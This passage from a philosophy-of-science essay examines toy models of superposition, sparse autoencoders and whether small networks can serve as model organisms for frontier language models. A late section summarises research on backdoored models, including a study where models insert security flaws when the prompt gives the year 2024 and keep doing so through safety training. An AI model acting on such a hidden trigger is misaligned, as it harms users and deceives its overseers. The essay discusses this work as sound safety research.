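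A network's total capacity is therefore limited, and capacity given to one feature is unavailable to others. If extra capacity helps less as a feature receives more of it, the best solution is to divide the capacity so that a little more would help every stored feature equally. Features that would benefit less than this from a little capacity receive none. If extra capacity instead helps more as a feature receives more of it, the best solution is to give some features whole dimensions and drop the rest. The limit on capacity explains why a network might drop a feature, store it in superposition or give it a dimension of its own, as Elhage and colleagues had found.

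This supports the original conclusion but does not correct the toy model in McMullin's sense. Scherlis and colleagues changed the model to make it easier to solve, which is the same reason scientists introduce distortions.

### Do the corrections add up?

The table compares six versions of the toy model.

| Version | Do features occur independently? | Are features equally common? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
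| Basic model, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Return the input |
| Linked features, 2022 | No | Yes | Return the input |
| Absolute value, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Compute absolute values |
| Scaling model of Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | Return the input |
| Random connections, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Compute ReLU(Ax + v) |
| Two exclusive sets, 2025 | No | Yes | Return the input |

Each later version changes one of these assumptions and keeps the other two. In one note, Olah and colleagues studied a harder task and correlated features, but in separate networks.

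Some of the changes do follow McMullin's pattern. Independence is the special case in which q = p², and returning the input is the special case in which A connects each feature only to itself and v is zero. Each new model therefore contains the old one, as Sommerfeld's model of hydrogen contains Bohr's. But the model with linked features and the model with random connections don't contain each other. The corrections all start from the 2022 model and don't build on one another.

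The result looks like Levins's collection of separate models, but it mostly lacks his justification, which depends on trade-offs. Matthewson's *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* describes a trade-off as a relationship that limits how far a model can have several good qualities at once. No such limit prevents someone from training one network on linked features that differ in frequency and also giving it random connections to compute. Levins's justification does apply to the capacity model and the two-feature calculation, because more realistic versions would be harder to solve.

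The corrections might not simply add together. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that scientists can rarely reverse an idealization, because putting an omitted factor back can alter the parts of the model that were already there. Factors that are negligible one at a time may also matter in combination. In the two-feature calculation, for example, a threshold stated in terms of the features' rarity no longer holds once they can occur together, so a researcher cannot keep the old threshold and add correlation to it. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues more generally that idealized models distort their targets as a whole, and that philosophers are wrong to divide them into accurate parts and harmless false parts.

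Knuuttila and Morgan also point out that a model adjusted for one situation may need new idealizations before it fits another. Liu and colleagues' scaling model matched the token directions in a language model's final weight matrix. A model of middle-layer neurons would need an activation function and a different task, and it might lack the complete list of tokens that made the comparison possible.

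Separate models can still support a shared conclusion. Luo and Chua describe how physicists came to trust early black-hole models' prediction of singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. These models assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. Their theorems define a singularity differently, as a place where the path of a particle or light ray ends. The two definitions do not always coincide, but Luo and Chua think they are close enough for the later work to justify the earlier models.

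Superposition has a similar kind of support. Features share dimensions in all six versions of the toy model, under conditions that vary from version to version. This agreement supports the general claim that features can share dimensions more than it supports any exact threshold or shape. The support is weaker than it is for singularities, because Penrose and Hawking's theorems cover a whole class of black holes, while each trained toy network covers only its own case.

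### Correcting a model without a theory

Neither family of toy network has the well-confirmed theory that Reutlinger and colleagues think McMullin's strategy requires. Without such a theory, researchers have no basis for deciding whether to add correlation, a harder task or a circle first, or for estimating how much of each a language model contains.

Reutlinger and colleagues also suggest a reply. Modellers can adjust a model to fit data, as the designers of the later income model did when they allowed agents to save. Similarly, Olah and colleagues compared their first network with a one-layer language model, saw that the network separated useful and interference weights too neatly, and tried a harder task.

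Their experience also shows the limits of this method. They wanted a network in which the two kinds of weight overlapped strongly and two training runs gave results that were neither identical nor split between two very different solutions, and they wanted both properties to last as training continued. By dividing the features into blocks and choosing how many were connected, they produced both properties, but the properties didn't last. Trying many settings until a toy network resembles a language model shows that the resemblance is possible, but other settings might have produced it too. A better test would be to fix the settings and then predict something about the language model that nobody had used to choose them.

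The data are also less secure than in economics. Economists can compare a model with recorded incomes, but nobody has a record of which weights in a language model are useful. For the language model, the researchers had to judge usefulness by whether a connection fitted their interpretation of the feature.

Every correction also makes the toy model harder to grasp, the difficulty Reutlinger and colleagues saw in Hedström's model of unemployment. They discuss a test by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. The two-feature model passes, since it is easy to see that two opposites interfere only when both are present. For the network with 128 features and random connections, even its designers found it "tricky" to choose settings that would produce the behaviour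 they wanted. If researchers corrected every assumption, they would be back to a language model they could not understand.

This is a good reason to keep the 2022 model, and Luo and Chua agree that scientists may go on using an idealized model after finding a more realistic one. The more complicated versions still help researchers find where the simple one goes wrong. For example, a researcher can continue to reason about two features in one dimension, as long as she asks how often they occur together as well as how rare they are.

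## Exploratory models and the concepts they produce

The toy model of superposition remains useful even though parts of it are wrong, because it is easy to reason with. Accounts that tie a model's value to its accuracy have trouble explaining this. Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, argues that exploration should rank with explanation, prediction and representation as a core function of scientific models. Scientists explore when they have no workable theory of a subject. They may lack the concepts to describe it, and may not know whether their observations belong to a single phenomenon. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position, since they have not settled what a feature is.

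### Four uses of an exploratory model

According to Gelfert, an exploratory model can be a starting point for inquiry, a proof of principle, a source of potential explanations, or a reason to reconsider what the model should be about. One model can have several of these four uses.

Traffic research got a starting point in 1953 from the American engineer Louis Pipes. Earlier researchers had compared traffic to a flowing liquid, with little success. Pipes assumed instead that each driver responds to the car in front:

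xₙ₋₁ = xₙ + d + Tvₙ + l

Here xₙ is a car's position, xₙ₋₁ is the position of the car ahead, d is the gap between them at rest, vₙ is the following car's speed, T sets how much extra distance that speed requires, and l is the length of the car ahead. With a resting gap of 2 metres, a T of 1 second and cars 5 metres long, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second stays 27 metres behind, measured between front bumpers. The equation is far from complete, but researchers later developed many more refined models of the same kind.

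The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey is both a proof of principle and a potential explanation. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = x(a − αy)

dy/dt = y(βx − b)

The prey breed at rate a, the predators die at rate b, and α and β set how strongly each species affects the other. Prey increase while there are fewer than a/α predators, and predators increase while there are more than b/β prey. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply and eat them until the predators begin to starve, and the cycle repeats. The model proves that smoothly varying numbers can reproduce such cycles, although real populations are whole numbers of animals. It also offers a potential explanation of the cycles seen in lynx and hares, because its cycles arise without famine or disease.

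Alan Turing's model of biological patterns ended up with a different target from the one he intended. In 1952, he wanted to know how an almost perfectly round embryo could develop into an animal with a definite shape. He imagined two chemicals. One spreads slowly and stimulates the production of both, while the other spreads quickly and suppresses the first. A small random excess of the first chemical grows into a peak, and the second chemical prevents other peaks from forming nearby. Further away, the second chemical is too dilute to prevent them, so another peak appears. The peaks form a regular pattern of spots or stripes.

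For decades, most developmental biologists considered Turing's model elegant but irrelevant. In fruit flies, a complicated set of genes turned out to determine the body's segments. Turing himself noticed that his model didn't explain why five petals are extremely common in flowers and seven are rare. Interest revived in the 1990s, when Shigeru Kondo and others studied striped fish. When a fish lost part of a stripe, a neighbouring stripe bent into the gap instead of the old pattern growing back. The same happened in simulations of Turing's model. In zebrafish, the pattern comes from interactions between pigment cells rather than from two chemicals spreading at different speeds. Researchers now apply the model to any process that combines short-range activation with long-range inhibition. They also use it to study how animals repair their patterns, which Turing did not set out to explain.

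### Judging a model that is not yet meant to be accurate

Gelfert proposes judging exploratory models by their fruitfulness. Researchers in a field can often agree on whether a step was fruitful, even though the standard differs between fields. If biologists had judged Turing's model only as a description of real organisms, they would have had to call it a failure for about forty years.

This standard excludes little, because almost anything a scientist does might lead somewhere. Gelfert admits that even a rough sketch could count as an exploratory model, and relies on history and context to separate informed exploration from guesswork. That works better for Turing's model than for one published in 2022, which has less history to draw on. Feest and Devezer (2025) treat systematically varying a model's settings as a crucial part of exploratory research, and stress that such research takes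 place while its concepts are still open. Their emphasis on open concepts suggests a stricter test for interpretability, namely whether a model leads to measurements that could show its own concepts to be mistaken.

Michela Massimi's *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models* (2019) argues that exploration can produce modal knowledge, knowledge of what is possible or impossible. She distinguishes models of things known not to exist from models of things that might exist. Her example of the first kind is James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried electromagnetic effects. According to Gelfert, Maxwell stressed the "provisional and temporary character" of his model. Massimi's example of the second kind is models of the supersymmetric particles that physicists have looked for at the Large Hadron Collider.

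The toy model of superposition can be read as representing either an imagined larger network or the layers of a language model. The first reading makes it a fiction, which researchers can judge only by whether it helps them, while the second makes it a hypothesis, which they can test by looking for superposition in those layers. Gelfert's *Probing Possibilities* (2019) holds that the value of toy, minimal and exploratory models does not depend mainly on whether they accurately represent a particular system. This is right about the fiction, but a claim about a language model must also be judged by whether it is accurate.

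### What the toy model started

Researchers had discussed superposition before 2022, but the toy model gave them a phase diagram and exact measures of dimensionality and interference. It also gave them networks with known features for testing new methods.

Elhage and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or reduce superposition during training and then look for the directions that remain. They also expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, because these models can have more neurons for the same amount of calculation. Such models use only some of their blocks of neurons on each input, so neurons that specialise in German, for instance, need not run on French text.

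Anthropic's attempt to build networks without superposition exposed a limit of the toy model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that the team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next word. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can assign all its probability to the right word a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split it equally among three words. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead mixes two features and is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between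 two words, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

These figures are based on the loss function that developers use to train language models. The toy model of superposition uses squared error, which is 0.5 for both arrangements. A researcher working only with the toy model would have had no reason to expect this cause of polysemantic neurons.

The target also changed, as it did for Turing's model. Elhage and colleagues originally wanted to understand why some neurons have a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues decided neurons were the wrong unit and looked for meaningful directions, whether or not they lined up with neurons.

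### How a sparse autoencoder works

They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers call its long list of possible directions a dictionary. Let h be the layer's activations on one piece of text. The autoencoder processes them as follows:

1. It calculates a strength for every direction in the dictionary, f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b), where E is a table of weights and b and c are lists of constants. After training, the ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero.
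2. It rebuilds the activations from the directions that remain, ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the i-th direction and has a length of 1.
3. Training compares the rebuilt activations with the originals and adjusts the weights, including the directions themselves, to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term of this loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the total strength, scaled by λ. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and c is zero. The autoencoder could use one direction for each neuron, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single strength of 1 rebuilds the same activations with a smaller penalty. The penalty therefore favours using few directions. The length of each direction is fixed at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty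 by using long directions and tiny strengths.

The size of the penalty, λ, also matters. If a single direction has a true strength of 1, the strength that minimises the loss is 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 2, and zero for any larger λ. A λ of 0.1 therefore gives a strength of 0.95.

### From known features to a language model

At first, nobody working on the problem could be sure that this method would find the right features, because other directions might have rebuilt the activations equally well. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested it in 2022 on artificial data inspired by the toy model of superposition. They chose random directions as features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and added up a few of them with random strengths to make each set of activations. To make the data more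 realistic, they made some features more common than others and introduced correlations between when different features occurred.

The autoencoder received only the finished activations. To score its dictionary, the researchers matched each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary and averaged the cosine of the angle between the two. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. If every angle were 10 degrees, the score would be 0.98.

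To the team's "slight surprise", the autoencoder recovered the true directions, provided that the penalty λ was roughly between 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many entries as there were true features still recovered almost all of them. But when the penalty was too small, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations accurately and still got the features wrong. This matters because researchers can measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations, but they don't have the true features to compare with its dictionary.

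The team therefore looked for signs of success that did not require knowing the answers. If either the penalty or the dictionary was too large, some entries never became active. Over the range of penalties that worked, the loss stayed roughly level. The researchers also expected separately trained dictionaries to agree when both were large enough, because there is only one correct dictionary among many incorrect ones. These signs look useful on the artificial data, but whether they work on a language model depends on how closely its activations resemble that data. When Conjecture applied the method to a small six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, the results differed enough from those on the artificial data that the team called for more experiments. The team later reported a closer match for a much smaller language model.

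Bricken and colleagues went further by studying a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on activations from 8 billion pieces of text, and focused on one with 4,096 entries. They concluded that a typical entry was interpretable, and that several had specific effects on the model's output and did not correspond to any single neuron.

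The team had also tried more powerful ways of finding directions. They chose the autoencoder partly because it resembles the language model's own layers. A stronger method might extract information from the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

"Towards Monosemanticity" sets three conditions for a good dictionary of features: people should be able to describe when each feature is active, the feature's effects on the output should fit that description, and the features together should account for much of what the layer does. The paper also reports looking for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and not finding a satisfactory one.

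### Can the method find what it assumes?

Conjecture's researchers built their data from sparse combinations of directions. Their experiment shows that an autoencoder can find such directions when they exist, but not that a language model contains them. Bricken and colleagues cited the toy model of superposition as one reason to look for sparse features that outnumber the neurons, and then designed their autoencoder to return such features. This concept of a feature could therefore influence what researchers observe.

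Suppose, for example, that a layer with two neurons stores exactly two features, one per neuron, so there is no superposition. The features sometimes occur alone, with a strength of 1, and sometimes together, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If the dictionary has room for a third entry, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by using that entry for the combination. A researcher would then see three features in two dimensions. The toy model's formula gives them dimensionalities of about 0.74, 0.61 and 0.5, which look like superposition even though the layer has none.

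A good check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports this test on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure rated the dictionary entries from these transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were also broadly similar. These findings held across different layers and model sizes.

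A likely reason is that a random transformer still receives real text. Its untrained embeddings give every word a direction, so the autoencoder can find an entry that is active whenever the word "dog" appears. That entry is easy to interpret, yet the transformer has learned nothing about dogs. An interpretable entry is therefore weak evidence that training put the feature there, although this result does not show that the features found in trained models are illusions.

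Changing a feature and observing how the model's output changes gives better evidence. The autoencoder learns only from activations, not from their effects on the model's answers, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check. Anthropic later ran this kind of test by swapping Texas for California inside Claude, whereas an untrained model would have no correct answer to change. Such an experiment supports the features it tests, but it cannot show that the rest of the dictionary is right or that no features are missing.

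The method has also done poorly on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. A linear probe is much simpler, since it learns a single direction from labelled examples. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

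Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a probe can only look for something researchers have thought of and can label, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a feature nobody expected. This is a fair answer to the charge that autoencoders are useless, but it makes the random-transformer result more worrying. Without labels to check a result against, researchers depend much more on whether an entry seems to make sense.

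The standard tests were still in doubt in 2026, because Shi and colleagues describe nearly random autoencoders that score highly on them. A sparse autoencoder remains a reasonable source of hypotheses about a language model. But researchers who want to claim that the model uses a particular feature should compare the result with those from an untrained network and a simpler method, and then test what happens when they change the feature.

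### Usefulness, application and confirmation

The concept of superposition has already been useful. It led researchers to a new method and to data for testing that method. In the same line of work, researchers also found a cause of polysemantic neurons that is absent from the toy model. These results would remain useful even if language models did not use superposition, just as Maxwell's work on electromagnetism remained useful after physicists abandoned the ether.

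The success of sparse autoencoders does not settle whether the concept applies to language models. *Case Study*, an assessment of the evidence for superposition, rates the hypothesis as validated in toy models but at most "causally suggestive" in real ones. It points out that a dictionary might also contain more features than there are neurons because the model stores information redundantly. Bricken and colleagues took no position on the more basic question of whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description, although they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. The strongest evidence still concerns token directions rather than the features that sparse autoencoders find.

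Even a language model that does use superposition might not behave like the toy model. To confirm the toy model, researchers would need to test something more specific that it predicts. *Case Study* identifies a suitable measurement that is still missing: how strongly other features respond as researchers gradually increase one of them. In the toy model, raising feature i to a strength s, with everything else absent, gives feature j an output of

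ReLU(s(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + bⱼ)

If the overlap between the directions is 0.1 and the bias is −0.2, feature j should stay at zero until s reaches 2, then rise by 0.1 for each further unit of s. Researchers could estimate the overlap and the bias from one set of texts, predict the response, and test the prediction on another set.

A match would be evidence for the toy model's account of interference as well as for superposition in general. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the later layers of a language model might correct interference that the toy model passes straight to its output. Researchers would have to measure the response in the same layer as well as in the final answer to find out whether this had happened.

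## Small trained networks as specimens

A network that stores five features in two dimensions is a poor imitation of a language model, but it is a neural network. Many models that philosophers of science discuss, such as the Phillips–Newlyn machine's model of an economy and Schelling's grid model of a city, are not examples of what they represent. Because toy networks and language models are both neural networks, a researcher can treat a toy network as a specimen of a neural network, much as a biologist treats a laboratory mouse as a specimen of a mammal.

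### What one instance proves

Elhage and colleagues wrote that neural networks have the properties they found "in at least some regimes", and one network is enough to prove that claim. The proof is unusually secure because the team knew the network's features and could show that superposition was a fact about the network and not just a convenient way to describe it.

One network with superposition does not show whether other networks have it, or how common it is. If a researcher trains 50 networks from different random starts and finds superposition in all of them, she can be 95% confident that at least 94% of networks trained this way would have it. But this figure does not apply to language models, because her procedure could not have produced one.

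An object can be an instance of one class and a model of another. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) discusses Mary Morgan's distinction along these lines, in which a laboratory mouse is representative of mice and possibly representative for humans. Similarly, a network trained to add modulo 113 is representative of networks with that design and task, apart from details such as its frequencies, which vary between runs. It may or may not also be representative for language models. Reutlinger and colleagues' account of toy models does not settle this, because they expressly set aside material models such as laboratory animals. A trained network is software, but researchers experiment on it much as they do on laboratory animals, by removing parts and observing what changes.

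### Mice, frogs and squid

Biologists often call any animal they experiment on a model organism. Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term for a special group of experimental organisms. Scientists choose most experimental organisms to suit a particular question. For example, guinea pigs, unlike pigeons, develop a disease like scurvy on certain diets, and experiments on them helped to reveal vitamin C.

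Ankeny and Leonelli separate two things that the word "target" usually covers. An organism's representational target is the phenomenon that scientists use it to study, and its representational scope is the range of organisms to which they extend the results. When early physiologists examined frog lungs, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals. The scope can also be narrow. Scott Gilbert studies how red-eared terrapins form their shells, and his results are valuable even if they apply only to turtles.

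Model organisms such as the mouse, the fruit fly and the nematode worm *C. elegans* have a much broader target and scope. Scientists want to understand the whole organism, including its genes, development and physiology, and hope to extend what they learn to many other species. For example, after researchers identified genes that control programmed cell death in *C. elegans*, later work found corresponding genes in humans. Scientists breed standard strains so that laboratories can work on nearly identical animals, and they share stocks, techniques and databases.

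Neither family of toy networks contains a model organism in this sense, because researchers usually train new networks for each question and study one phenomenon in them. GPT-2 comes closer. Anyone can download an exact copy, so the copies are more uniform than mice of any strain, and many research groups have examined different parts of the network.

Small algorithmic networks resemble what biologists call Krogh organisms more than they resemble model organisms. The Danish physiologist August Krogh observed in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal that is most convenient to study. One example is a squid with a nerve fibre so large that scientists could easily control and measure its electrical activity. Modular addition is similarly convenient because its exact rules make a learned algorithm easier to recognise. But an organism that is convenient because it is extreme may not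 be typical, and *Model Organisms* (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Krogh organisms usually do not support generalisations the way model organisms can.

The same entry discusses whether neural networks can serve as model organisms for the study of minds. They share no evolutionary history with animals, and it is unclear which animals they would represent. For such reasons, the philosopher Hardalupas classifies them as Krogh organisms. These objections are weaker when the target is another neural network, since both at least perform the same kinds of calculation. But a researcher still has to say which other networks the result applies to, and why.

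### Reasoning from a specimen to a class

Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that scientists draw conclusions from laboratory organisms and from theoretical models in fundamentally different ways. Their example of a theoretical model is the Lotka–Volterra model, which Vito Volterra built to explain why predators made up a larger share of the fish in the Adriatic after fishing there almost stopped during the First World War.

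In the model, the average numbers of predators and prey over a cycle are a/α and b/β. Fishing that removes both at a rate f lowers the prey's growth rate from a to a − f and raises the predators' death rate from b to b + f. The averages become (a − f)/α predators and (b + f)/β prey. When fishing stops, the average number of predators rises and that of prey falls, as happened in the Adriatic. Volterra knew exactly what he had put into the model. He could apply it to the Adriatic because he had reason to believe that real predators and prey affect each other's numbers in the way his equations assume.

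Biologists who work with fruit flies collect the animal from the wild rather than specifying it in this way. Even if they later breed and modify it, they treat it as a sample of a larger class. Levy and Currie describe the inference from the fly to other species as an empirical extrapolation, which needs evidence that the sample is representative. They discuss two sources of such evidence.

One kind of evidence is circumstantial, meaning that a known similarity in broad features makes a similarity in detail more likely. By studying the squid's giant nerve fibre, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel. Other experiments had already shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in nerves and other tissues from many species, including frogs and crustaceans. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested the basic mechanism might be the same in all of them.

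The other is common descent. Nobody can measure the metabolism of a living colossal squid, which lives in deep Antarctic waters, so the biologists Rosa and Seibel used measurements from smaller squid in the same family. If these relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid probably inherited it. Rosa and Seibel estimated that the colossal squid needs very little food, and inferred that it probably waits for its prey rather than chasing it.

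A biologist can also look for the same feature directly in the other species. Levy and Currie say the laboratory organism is then only a guide to what to look for and does not itself support the conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark used small networks trained on modular addition in this way when they looked for circles in GPT-J.

GPT-J shares these circles with the small networks, so it is a reasonable hypothesis that it combines them by the Clock method. The circles are only circumstantial evidence for this, because the Pizza networks have them too.

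Some philosophers reject the contrast between specimens and models. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, applies the DEKI account to laboratory organisms. On his view, an inference from a mouse to a human is justified when the mouse exemplifies a property and an appropriate key converts that property into a claim about humans. Ankeny and Leonelli object that appealing to ancestry leaves out much of what biologists do to make an organism useful. These disagreements matter for a general theory of models, but both sides need evidence connecting the organism to the species it is used to study. Inferences from a small network need the same kind of evidence, whether a researcher calls the network a specimen or a representation.

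### What could replace common descent

Biologists have reason to expect related organisms to be alike, because parents pass their genes to their offspring. But a network that starts from random weights inherits no circuits from any other network. If two such networks learn the same circuit, the similarity is more like that between bird and bat wings, which evolved separately.

Biologists can also reason from similarities of this kind. Rosa and Seibel estimated how much food the colossal squid needs and compared it with the needs of fast predators from other lineages. They could make this comparison because animals that live in the same way face similar demands. For neural networks, the equivalent would be an argument that similar problems and constraints lead training to similar solutions. It could draw on architecture, training and data.

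Small algorithmic networks are moderately similar to language models in architecture. Most are transformers, although they are far shallower and narrower. But small differences in design can change the algorithm a network learns, as they did with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The toy model of superposition is less similar to language models because it has no attention.

Training is another common cause, since developers train small and large networks by the same general procedure. But the details matter. For example, weight decay helped produce grokking in one toy family and suppressed strong superposition in the other. A researcher who appeals to shared training therefore also has to consider how strong the weight decay was and what error the network was trained to reduce.

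The analogy is weakest for data and tasks. A network trained on modular addition learns only from sums, so any circuit that reduces its error on sums is worth the weights it uses. A language model uses the same weights to predict recipes, arguments and computer code, and sums are a tiny part of its training text, so it might add by a method that is worse at addition but shares more circuitry with other tasks. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they have more in common with one another than with either toy family.

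Networks do have something very close to common descent in one case. Developers often make a new language model by copying the weights of an existing one and training it further. If two models made from the same original contain the same circuit, the original probably contained it too, and a third model made from that original may have kept the circuit. Rosa and Seibel used the same two-step reasoning. Levy and Currie note that researchers have already applied methods from evolutionary biology to the history of human languages, so such reasoning does not strictly require living things.

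Many bacteria take up genes from unrelated bacteria, which makes their ancestry hard to trace. Similarly, language models can resemble each other because developers sometimes train one model on text that another produced. No frontier language model descends from a network trained only on modular arithmetic or invented features.

### Which networks make the best specimens

The toy model of superposition is a real trained network, but that does not automatically make it a specimen in Levy and Currie's sense. They point out that scientists can use living things as theoretical models. In one study, researchers selected yeast for larger size until it formed clumps of many cells. They wanted to learn how multicellular life can arise rather than about yeast in particular, so the key question was whether the laboratory conditions were like those under which multicellular life evolved.

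Elhage and colleagues used their network in much the same way. They invented its features to imitate real ones but let training set the weights, so the results could surprise them. A researcher who wants to apply those results to a language model still has to ask whether the invented features are like the real ones. Volterra faced the same sort of question about the fish in his model, unlike a biologist who samples a wild population.

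Small language models make much better specimens than the two toy families, because they learn from real text and nobody chooses which features they represent. The table compares all three. The ranking is an interpretation, since Levy and Currie did not discuss neural networks.

| | Small language models | Small algorithmic networks | Toy model of superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually a transformer | Usually a transformer with very few layers | A single compression and recovery |
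| Data | Text | Every input comes from one exact task | Invented features |
| Task | Predict the next piece of text | Give the one right answer | Return the input |
| Who determines the features? | Training | Training | The researchers |
| Could a larger language model share its ancestry? | Yes, if both come from the same original | No | No |
| Closest biological comparison | A model organism | A Krogh organism | Yeast used as a theoretical model |
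| Fit as a specimen | Best | Intermediate | Worst |

This ranking measures how good a sample each network is of the class that includes frontier models, not how useful it is. The toy model of superposition ranks last, but its link to the scaling of language models is better supported than many findings from small language models, because Liu and colleagues identified a geometrical reason for the link and then examined the larger models directly.

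Small language models are also a biased sample. According to Levy and Currie, the biologists Bolker and Raff complained that scientists choose model organisms partly for convenience, and that convenient species tend to lack important features such as complex life cycles. Ankeny and Leonelli add that *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are highly specialised animals, whose genes often differ greatly from the corresponding genes in mammals. Interpretability researchers likewise prefer networks small enough to trace. If an ability appears only in much larger models, researchers cannot learn how it works by studying small ones. Many small models have also had only the initial training on text, whereas developers train commercial models further to follow instructions and solve problems.

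### Peas, mice and patients

A researcher who presents a result about a small network can expect someone to ask for proof that it applies to large language models. The researcher could reply that other sciences also began with convenient cases. Gregor Mendel discovered regularities in heredity by crossing peas, whose traits he could easily count, and medical researchers still learn a great deal from mice. On this view, small networks let researchers learn what a complete explanation looks like before they ask which parts of it hold in larger systems.

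This is a good defence of studying small networks, but it gives no reason to expect any particular finding to carry over to large ones. Mendel, for example, could not have learned from peas alone that hawkweeds would be an exception. When he crossed hawkweeds, their offspring did not follow the pattern he had found in peas. Biologists later learned that hawkweeds mostly produce seeds without fertilisation.

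Medicine offers a rough idea of how often findings carry over. In 2006, Daniel Hackam and Donald Redelmeier followed up 76 animal studies that had appeared in leading journals and received more than 500 citations each. Randomised trials in humans had confirmed 28 of the results and contradicted 14, a third of those tested. The other 34 had not been tested in such trials. The failure rate may well be higher for less celebrated studies. The exact figures don't apply to neural networks, but they show that a field can rely heavily on its specimens and still often be wrong about its target.

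The surgeon Judah Folkman's work shows that a general idea can succeed where a specific result does not. In the 1990s, his laboratory shrank tumours in mice with two proteins that stop new blood vessels from growing. He warned that he could promise good results only in mice. In 2004, American regulators approved bevacizumab, a different drug that also interferes with blood vessel growth. Folkman's proteins did much less well in early American trials, although China approved a modified version of one of them in 2005.

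Research on addition has followed a similar pattern so far. The general idea of circles carried over to GPT-J, but the particular frequencies did not. This single case cannot show how often general ideas carry over.

The comparison with mice also omits one of the main reasons for using them. Ankeny and Leonelli note that scientists accepted guinea pigs as substitutes for humans especially when testing an early treatment on people would have been unethical. Deleting part of an openly available language model raises no comparable ethical problem. The experiment may be expensive or its result hard to interpret, and researchers usually cannot examine the internals of a company's private model, but they can often test an idea from a small network on a fairly large one within months. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse than medical researchers for leaving an extrapolation untested.

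### Model organisms of misalignment

In AI safety, the phrase "model organism" usually refers instead to an AI system in which researchers have deliberately produced a dangerous failure in order to study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers intend. They observed that there was hardly any strong evidence about the most worrying possibilities, such as systems that trick their training process or their operators. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared this work to studies in which scientists create a disease in mice to try to understand it.

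Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study, for example, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training often did not remove this behaviour in the largest models.

These models are better specimens than toy networks in some respects and worse in others. They are language models, and researchers often make them by further training an existing one, so they may come from the same original model as ones that people use. But the researchers put the harmful trait there on purpose, so its presence is no evidence that ordinary training would produce it. With modular addition, the researchers chose the task but the network found the algorithm. A trait put there on purpose may also differ from one that arises in ordinary training, just as tumours in mice bred to develop them may differ from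 those that people get.

*Three types of model organism* divides this research by purpose. Researchers build worst-case models, such as sleeper agents, to give safety methods the hardest possible test. They build constructed models to learn how a system with a particular trait, such as a hidden goal, would behave. They produce natural models by making a realistic change to training and observing the effects. In one case, training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave far beyond that task.

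Natural models are the closest to toy networks, because the researchers do not choose the result directly. They can also prove only the same limited kind of claim. A reader of the essay commented that a model organism can show that a type of failure exists but never that it doesn't. A natural model shows that one training procedure can produce the failure, and a developer who uses a different procedure still has to check for it.

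For constructed models, the essay recommends creating the same trait in several independent ways. If the resulting models all behave alike, researchers can be more confident that a real system with the trait would too. Starting from unrelated language models would give stronger evidence, because if every version began as a copy of the same model, the shared behaviour might come from that model rather than the trait.

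## Inferring from small networks to frontier models

Agreement among several small networks makes a result more trustworthy, but a frontier model may still differ from all of them. To find out whether it does, researchers need some evidence about the frontier model itself. Needing this evidence can seem to defeat the purpose of studying small networks, which is to learn what researchers cannot easily learn from large ones.

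### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about inferences from laboratory animals to people and from pilot programmes to wider populations. Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers study a model because they cannot learn what they want to know by studying the target directly.
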